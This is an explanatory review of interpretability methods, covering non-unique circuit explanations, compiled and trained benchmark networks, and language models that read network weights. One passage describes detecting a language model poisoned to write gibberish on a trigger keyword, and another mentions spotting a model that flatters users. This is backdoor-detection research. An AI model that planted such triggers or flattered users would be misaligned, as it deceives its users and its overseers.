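Scientists often choose the simplest theory that fits the data. In the XOR network with four surviving formulas, doing so narrows the options to two. The four formulas had 12 perfect mappings to the network in total. Rejecting the two formulas with a redundant step leaves 4 mappings, and preferring the formula with fewer negations leaves 2. The remaining mappings are equally simple. They use the same formula and the same neuron for NAND, but one places OR in the first neuron of the first layer and the other places it in the third. Méloux and colleagues also question whether one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

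*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on treating explanations as statistical estimates, makes the same point with an example. Suppose an input turns on two parts, A and B, and the output is on if either of them is. A circuit containing only A reproduces the behaviour, and so does one containing only B. Swapping A and B turns one circuit into the other, so we can't choose between them by picking the simpler one. Both are also wrong as explanations of the network, because each leaves out half of the mechanism.

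In language models, choosing the simplest explanation can leave out even more. Chen and colleagues found a circuit for the indirect-object task with only three connections. It is much simpler than the 26-head circuit in GPT-2 small, but it can't represent most of the steps that path patching revealed there. None of the three connections was essential, since the search still found good circuits when any one was removed. Preferring simpler circuits helps discard redundant steps, but the model may not normally use the smallest circuit that can do a task.

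### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Some researchers take a pragmatic view and don't require a single explanation. They consider an explanation good enough if it predicts what the network will do and lets people control it. Méloux and colleagues note that Wu and colleagues used this reasoning to defend DAS against the charge of finding illusions, since the subspaces it finds do predict and change the output.

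This standard is reasonable if the researcher states which predictions and what kind of control it requires. For example, the formula for the OR-NAND network predicts every output of the difference network but fails to predict the effects of interventions. The kind of control needed depends on the purpose. In the example with A and B, knowing about one of them is enough to turn the output on, but turning it off requires knowing about both.

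Other researchers want criteria strict enough to leave one explanation. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring each explanation to account for every part of the network, with a causal reason for any part it leaves out, and testing it against several criteria. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends more varied interventions when several parts can each produce the behaviour. In the example, removing A alone leaves the output on, which refutes the explanation that contains only A. Removing B alone refutes the explanation that contains only B, while "A or B" passes both tests.

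Adding tests is the most promising way to narrow the set of explanations that fit perfectly, because a new test can rule explanations out but can't add any. More than one may still remain, since many mappings have an IIA of 1. Researchers also don't know in advance which intervention will separate the remaining candidates.

Another view is that several descriptions can be true at once. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which start from different basic quantities but make the same predictions. Something similar may be true of the clock and pizza algorithms, if both are versions of a more abstract algorithm for modular addition. But not every disagreement can be explained this way. Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared explanations with the same purpose and level of detail. "This neuron computes OR" and "this neuron computes AND" may both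 fit its activations, but they predict different results when someone changes the neuron.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* combines parts of these views. Researchers may choose what to explain, what form the explanation can take and how to measure its errors, and different choices can lead to different good explanations. After that, which explanations fit best is a fact about the network. If several fit equally well, the paper recommends reporting all of them instead of picking one. For the XOR network with four surviving formulas, researchers could report that the network computes AND and OR and combines them, and that the tests don't determine where it computes OR.

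## How the search differs between designed and trained networks

When several explanations of a trained network pass every test, researchers have no design to consult to find out which one is right. They therefore test the methods themselves on designed systems, where they can check the answer.

### A microprocessor as a test case

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied methods that neuroscientists use on brains to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and several other early home computers. Engineers understand this chip at every level. Transistors form logic gates, gates form adders, and adders form part of an arithmetic unit that works on numbers held in the chip's registers. The simulation included all 3,510 transistors, and the researchers could record or change any signal in it. They used three video games, Donkey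 Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the behaviours to explain.

Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether each of three games still started. Disabling 1,565 of the transistors had no effect, 1,560 stopped all three games, and 385 stopped only one or two. They call it grossly misleading to conclude that a transistor only Donkey Kong needs is specific to Donkey Kong, because each transistor only helps with some simple operation such as adding bits. Suppose one transistor passes the carry from one bit of an adder to the next. Disabling it may crash a game that produces that carry while starting but won't affect the others, so the result depends on which numbers each game happens to add.

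Other analyses had similar results. A program that grouped transistors by their connections found several "types", some of which matched real functions such as storing a bit, although the chip physically has only one type. Jonas and Kording also analysed the activity of single transistors and of the whole chip, and found plenty of structure, but not the hierarchy of registers, adders and gates that engineering students learn.

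Optimisation can't explain the difficulty, since the chip has a clean modular design, and neither can a shortage of data. The choice of task was part of the problem, because starting a game uses so many of the chip's functions. Jonas and Kording suggest that disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation.

The study also didn't start from a candidate algorithm. A researcher who suspected that some part was an adder could test it on 3 + 4 and 3 + 5, which are 011 + 100 and 011 + 101 in binary. Only 3 + 5 produces a carry from the lowest bit. Copying that carry into the run on 3 + 4 should change the answer from 7 to 9, because the carry is worth 2. The study is therefore good evidence against removing and recording parts without a hypothesis, but weak evidence against tests that swap variables between runs.

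### Compiled transformers

Tracr, the compiler mentioned earlier, provides test cases much closer to language models. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, describe its programming language, RASP, whose operations correspond to a transformer's parts. An operation on each token separately becomes an MLP layer, and an operation that gathers information from other tokens becomes an attention head. A program that computes what share of the tokens so far are x's needs one of each. On the input "x a c x", it computes these values:

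| Token | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the token an x? (MLP layer) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Share of x's so far (attention head) | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The compiled network's residual stream has 14 entries. Twelve hold the input, and the other two each hold one variable from the table. Tracr reserves a separate part of the stream for each variable from the first layer to the last, so anyone with the compiler's labels can read the variables directly.

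Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024), in *TracrBench*, collected 121 RASP programs with their compiled networks. A method that can interpret trained networks should also succeed on compiled ones, but the reverse may not hold, because compiled weights are much sparser and simpler. They therefore recommend compiled networks for testing methods but not for developing them. Lindner and colleagues likewise call success on their networks a minimum bar, since a method could exploit the tidy layout of the variables.

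A method's failure on a compiled network is not conclusive either, because some methods may rely on properties that only trained networks have, as Lindner and colleagues point out. The circuit treated as correct can also be wrong for the experiment, as Miller and colleagues found with the x-counting network's zero-ablation circuit.

Lindner and colleagues also tested how a known algorithm changes when an optimiser slightly alters the network. They trained a single matrix to compress the residual stream into fewer entries and kept all other weights fixed. The training penalised wrong outputs and any difference between a layer's output and that of the same layer in the original network. The x-counting network did as well with 6 entries as with 14. With 8 entries, the optimiser kept the variables needed for the task mostly separate, dropped the irrelevant tokens and stored the positions in overlapping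 directions.

A compiled sorting network changed more under compression. It was still almost perfectly accurate, but its layers' outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the originals. The main cause was a change in how the network stored the place each number should move to. Tracr had used a row of yes-or-no entries, such as (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) for place 2 out of 0 to 4, while the compressed network seemed to use a single number. A linear probe for "the place is 2" would work on the row but not on the single number, because 2 lies between other possible values. The compiler's labels had therefore become unreliable even though the optimiser had very little freedom.

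### Training a network to follow a known algorithm

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, wanted networks with realistic weights and a reliable answer key. They trained new transformers from scratch, but chose beforehand which head or MLP layer should hold each variable of a program. The training minimised

loss = L(behaviour) + L(swap) + βL(strict)

where β was between 0.4 and 10 depending on the task. L(behaviour) penalises wrong answers on ordinary inputs. L(swap) penalises the network if swapping a variable's assigned part between two inputs doesn't have the effect that the program predicts. L(strict) penalises it if swapping a part with no assigned variable changes the output.

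An example shows why the last term is necessary. Suppose the program computes V = 3x and outputs V + 2, and the network has three hidden units,

h₁ = 3x, h₂ = x, h₃ = −x, output = h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + 2

with V assigned to h₁. For x = 1 the output is 5. Swapping in h₁ from a run with x = 4 gives 12 + 1 − 1 + 2 = 14, as the program predicts, so L(swap) is zero. But swapping h₂ instead gives 3 + 4 − 1 + 2 = 8, although the program has no variable there. The units h₂ and h₃ affect the output and normally cancel out. When Gupta and colleagues trained networks without L(strict), some parts outside the intended circuit had large effects of this kind.

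The full collection has 86 networks, 85 based on RASP programs and one on a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit. Gupta and colleagues evaluated 16 of the RASP networks and the indirect-object one in detail. The networks' weights are distributed much more like those of ordinary trained networks than the weights of Tracr's networks are. For 11 randomly chosen tasks, Gupta and colleagues also ablated the parts that the ACDC search had rejected. The effect on accuracy correlated better with the effect in ordinary networks than the effect in Tracr's networks did.

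In benchmark tests on the collection, ACDC was clearly better than a method that learns masks over whole components, which an earlier comparison had left uncertain. EAP with integrated gradients came close to ACDC, while plain EAP did poorly. On the language models in the MIB benchmark, however, plain EAP was about as good as the integrated-gradients version on three of the four tasks shown earlier. The two benchmarks use different measures, but these results are still a reason not to assume that a ranking of methods on one kind of network holds for another.

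The training also removes some of the difficulties of ordinary networks. A backup copy of a variable would keep its old value after a swap and pull the output back towards the old answer, so L(swap) discourages backups. The researchers chose where each variable is stored, as in a designed network. And because each network does only one task, Gupta and colleagues expect it to have too few features to show superposition. A method that finds the circuits in these networks has shown that it handles realistic weights, but it has hardly been tested on redundancy or on variables in unexpected places.

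### One reader for both kinds of network

In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that the language model GPT-6 Astra could tell which game a network had learned to play from a list of its 17,253 weights. This made designed and trained networks easier to compare. Astra could also write the weights of game-playing networks from scratch, an ability they call weight-space programming.

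Astra had very different amounts of help across these experiments. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, found only three in which Astra read raw weights without tools, all on networks of at most 172,000 weights. Astra always analyzed language models by writing Python programs. When it had to pick out a language model that tended to flatter users, it failed with the weights and Python, but succeeded in all three attempts once it could see the model's attention patterns. The strength of the evidence also varies, from thousands of trials for some results to three or four correct answers for others (Maier 2026, *Weight-Space Programming*).

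In the Alan Turing Institute's replication, Goworek and colleagues compared a network trained by reinforcement learning with networks for Breakout that Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 had written.

| | Written by Astra | Written by Opus 5.5 | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weights set | 4% | 6% | nearly all |
| Median size of those weights | 10 | 30 | 0.08 |
| Largest weight | 1,000 | 108 | below 9 |

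Astra's network uses only 6 of its 32 first-layer units. The weights into its second layer are so large, in the hundreds, that the units there are either off or fully on.

Goworek and colleagues asked Astra and Opus 5.5 to translate this network into Python code. Both could use programs to analyse the weights but were told not to run the network. Each produced code that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested, and both noticed that the network ignores the bricks. Their account also matched Astra's own description of the design. This matters because matching outputs alone would not establish the algorithm, as the two XOR networks show.

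For trained networks, Goworek and colleagues made up two new games and added a version of Whac-A-Mole, in which the player hits moles that pop up from holes. They trained a network on each game and asked Astra three times what each network did. Astra always recovered the layout, such as the three-by-three grid of holes, but mostly missed the rules. It described the player as collecting a mole by stepping on it, when the player has to stand there and choose the "do nothing" action. In a game about an asteroid falling towards a spaceship, it described the moving hazards but not that the ship was firing them. In just one run, on a shooting game, it identified that "up" and "down" fired shots.

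Reading the layout is also less impressive than it sounds, because each input to these networks represents a labelled kind of object in a particular square. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, used three lines of Python to plot the first-layer weights as heatmaps, and a person can recognise most of the original games from them.

In the replication, readers recovered the whole program of Astra's designed network, while Astra recovered only the surface of the trained networks. The readers could use Python and Astra had no tools, so the experiments don't show how much of the difference comes from whether the weights were designed or trained.

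### Learned weights and unseen data

*Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* applies the same rules to designed and trained networks. Its benchmark, WEBench, has 210 tasks in which a language model must build, change or analyse small networks. The model can write programs that work on the weights, but it can't train anything and can run a network at most 50 times. GPT-6 Astra passed 1,218 of 1,461 instances, or 83%.

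Astra passed all 478 instances in which a program constructed the weights. Of its 243 failures, 241 were on networks with learned weights. In the other two, Astra received no weights and had to write a photo classifier from the class names.

This suggests that learned weights are harder to understand, but missing data may also explain many of the failures. In 228 of them, the right answer depended on how the network behaves on real data that Astra didn't get to see, such as a hidden set of photographs. We can partly separate these two factors using the published totals.

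| | Answer doesn't depend on unseen data | Answer depends on unseen data |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed weights | 0 of 478 failed | no instances |
| Learned weights | 15 of 241 failed (6%) | 228 of 742 failed (31%) |

The bottom right cell includes the seven instances without supplied weights, two of which Astra failed.

Among tasks that don't depend on unseen data, the failure rate is 0% for constructed weights and 6% for learned ones (95% interval 1% to 12%). Unseen data makes a larger difference, raising the failure rate for learned weights from 6% to 31%. If all six borderline task families were classified the other way, only 2 failures would remain among about 260 instances with learned weights and no unseen data. No task combined constructed weights with unseen data, so the benchmark doesn't test whether Astra would have failed there too.

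WEBench is therefore only weak evidence that learned weights are inherently hard to read, but better evidence that readers struggle to predict what a network will do on data they don't have.

A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 29 of 30 instances from ten of the hardest tasks, compared with 13 for GPT-6 Astra. On the 15 instances that depended on unseen photographs, GPT-6.2 Astra passed 14 and GPT-6 Astra passed 1. These figures somewhat exaggerate the gain, because the 30 instances were the ones on which GPT-6 Astra had done worst. It had passed 59% of all instances of those ten tasks. But GPT-6.2 Astra worked from the same network weights under the same rules, so a lack of information in the weights can't explain most of the earlier failures. The learned networks had at most about 400,000 parameters, so the result may not extend to networks as large as language models.

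### Without a specification

A reader who decides that a unit in a designed network means "the ball is moving left" can check this against the design. A trained network has no such design to check, and the reader may get the structure from the weights but the name from memory. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) found a way to separate what comes from the weights from what comes from memory.

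Ahmed trained small image classifiers of about 125,000 parameters and gave Claude Opus 5.5 their weights without the class names. One had learned CIFAR-10, a well-known set of photographs with ten classes. Its output weights fall into two groups, one for the four kinds of vehicle and one for the six kinds of animal. Opus 5.5 found these groups and named the dataset with 90% confidence.

Ahmed then renumbered the outputs so that the vehicles moved from positions 0, 1, 8 and 9 to 2, 4, 5 and 7. The network worked as well as before. Opus 5.5 found the four vehicle outputs at their new positions, but concluded that the order was standard and took them for animals. It interpreted nine pairs of classes, all incorrectly. It had read the grouping from the weights, but apparently remembered the names from the dataset's usual order.

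This was a single run without tools, on a different model from Astra, so it doesn't show how language models in general read weights. Renumbering is still an easy and widely useful control. It leaves the computation unchanged, so an explanation derived from the weights should identify the same outputs at their new positions.

The meaning of an internal variable needs a similar check, on real inputs. In a classifier of satellite images, Opus 5.5 found a feature for dark green that favoured output 4, and labelled that output "frog". When Ahmed ran the images through the network, the feature was most active on trees, and output 4 was in fact the class for trees.

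### Without enforced modules

Designers and compilers keep variables separate to keep track of them. An optimiser changes weights in whatever way lowers the error, so it may spread a variable over many units or use one unit for several variables. Researchers can usefully ask what each of the six first-layer units in Astra's Breakout network does, but in a trained network they must first find out whether individual units are the right parts to study.

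Researchers studying a trained network have to learn the alignment map from experiments, for example with DAS, and test groups of units together, as with the addition neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. The compressed sorting network shows that a variable's encoding can change as well as its location. If a probe for one encoding fails, researchers should try probes for other encodings before concluding that the variable is missing.

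Some training procedures impose structure that helps show what a network computes. In one WEBench task, Astra had to merge parts of two photo classifiers into a smaller network. According to the task statement, some units had been trained to have no negative weights. Astra noticed that the inputs to these units are never negative either. The sum inside a unit such as ReLU(2a + 3b + 1) therefore can't fall below zero, so the unit always equals 2a + 3b + 1. About 110 of the 128 units in each part were of this kind, and Astra could replace them with one small linear map. It passed all 70 instances without needing to test the result on photographs.

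The weights in this task were learned, but the constraint made part of the network as predictable as a designed one. It is therefore worth finding out which constraints held during training before running any experiments.

### Redundant parts

A designer who needs a variable once will usually compute it once. An optimiser won't necessarily remove a spare copy that does no harm, and a common training penalty can even favour using both copies. Suppose two units hold the same value, and the weights the output gives them must sum to 1. The squared weights add up to 1 if the output reads from only one unit, but to ½ if it gives each unit a weight of ½. A penalty on squared weights therefore favours reading from both equally, in which case removing either unit removes only half of the signal.

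WEBench gives an idea of how much of a trained layer can be removed. Astra had to shrink a photo classifier's last convolutional layer, which had 128 channels (groups of units that apply the same filter across the image). Without any photographs, it used a statistical model of the channels to adjust the next layer so that the remaining channels could stand in for the removed ones. It cut the layer to as few as 12 channels and passed all 50 instances. The original network used all 128, so a list of 12 that are enough doesn't describe what the network normally does.

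In a designed network without duplicate parts, ablating each part once may be enough to find the parts that matter. In a trained network, researchers should also ablate parts in groups, because the remaining parts can compensate when one is removed (self-repair).

### Dependence on the training data

Trained weights contain traces of the data. If an input is never active during training, the optimiser never changes the weights leading out of it, and they keep their small random starting values. This is why the heatmaps of the game networks show where each kind of object appeared. After a short training run, an early Whac-A-Mole network from Goworek and colleagues relied on six holes instead of nine. Astra identified the correct six from the network's weights but mistook the game for a treasure hunt.

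Such traces are easy to mistake for a mechanism. Goworek and colleagues trained two small language models, one of them on data that taught it to write gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared. Reading only the weights, Astra identified the poisoned model in all ten runs but never found the keyword. The weights for a few rare tokens had changed from their starting values in that model only. Astra took those tokens for the trigger, but they probably came from the gibberish.

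Other traces are more precise. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which store the variance of each unit's input over the training data. If a filter has weights w₁, w₂ and so on, the variance of its output is

var = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼ cov(i, j)

where cov(i, j) is the covariance of inputs i and j. Suppose three filters with weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) have variances of 4, 1 and 7. The two inputs then have variances of 4 and 1, and their covariance is (7 − 4 − 1)/2, or 1. In a WEBench task where some colour values were missing from every photograph, Astra used 96 stored variances in this way to work out how colours vary together. It then rewrote the first layer to fill in the missing values, and passed 49 of 50 instances without seeing a photograph.

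However, the weights don't contain everything about the data. In another task, Astra had to give a dog classifier new classes that each combined two similar breeds. It averaged the two breeds' weights, which failed in all ten instances because a photograph normally shows only one of the two breeds. Suppose the weights for breed A are (2, 0), those for breed B are (0, 2), and a photograph of A produces the features (4, 1). Breed A's weights score 8, but the average, (1, 1), scores only 5, so an unrelated breed with a score of 6 would win. Taking the larger weight in each place gives (2, 2), which scores 10. This rule works because the features are never negative. When the researchers added that fact to the task, Astra found the rule on its own and passed eight of ten instances.

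Testing a trained network on made-up inputs can be worse than using no inputs at all. One WEBench task required Astra to merge two classifiers in which half of the retrained units did nothing useful on photographs. In the harder versions, those units had been trained to respond to artificial images, so when Astra tested the units on images it had made itself, it kept the wrong ones. As this training grew stronger, Astra's passes fell from 10 in 10 attempts to 2 in 10. A rule of 15 to 30 lines of code that kept the units whose weights had changed most during retraining solved nearly all of the harder attempts.

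Researchers studying a trained network therefore need inputs from its training data, or at least a good estimate of their statistics, and should say which inputs their explanation covers. An explanation of a designed network can also be limited to certain inputs. The code translated from Astra's Breakout network matches the network even on impossible boards, because the network's decision units always switch fully on or off. Opus 5.5's decision units have smaller weights, so exact rules describe its network only on boards that can occur in a game. A designer can state this range in advance, but researchers have to discover it for a trained network.

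### Building networks that are easier to read

Designing networks instead of training them would avoid these difficulties, but at present this works only for tasks that somebody could write a program for. When Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write a network that recognises handwritten digits, its networks were right 50% of the time on average. Simply comparing each image with the average image of each digit gave 82%, and training a network of the same size gave 97%.

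Another way is to train networks under constraints that make them easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, published in November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few inputs and outputs, so tracing its connections becomes practical.

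Gao and colleagues looked for the smallest circuits that could do simple tasks with everything else mean-ablated. One task was to close quoted text with the matching mark, single or double. In the circuit they found, one neuron detects quotation marks of either kind and another distinguishes single from double. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies its type from the second. Across their tasks, such circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

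Sparse models still have no specification, so Gao and colleagues had to find each circuit by experiment and work out what its neurons meant. Sparsity therefore mainly helps with the lack of modules. At a fixed size, setting more weights to zero made circuits simpler but predictions worse. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the researchers struggled to keep circuits simple beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They estimated that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of similar ability.

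Sparse models are so inefficient that they are unlikely to replace ordinary ones soon, so Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models alongside existing ordinary models, with linear maps to translate activations between the two. In early experiments, changing a variable in the sparse model and translating the change had some of the expected effects on the ordinary model. An explanation found this way depends on the linear maps, which researchers would have to test on the ordinary model like any other alignment map.
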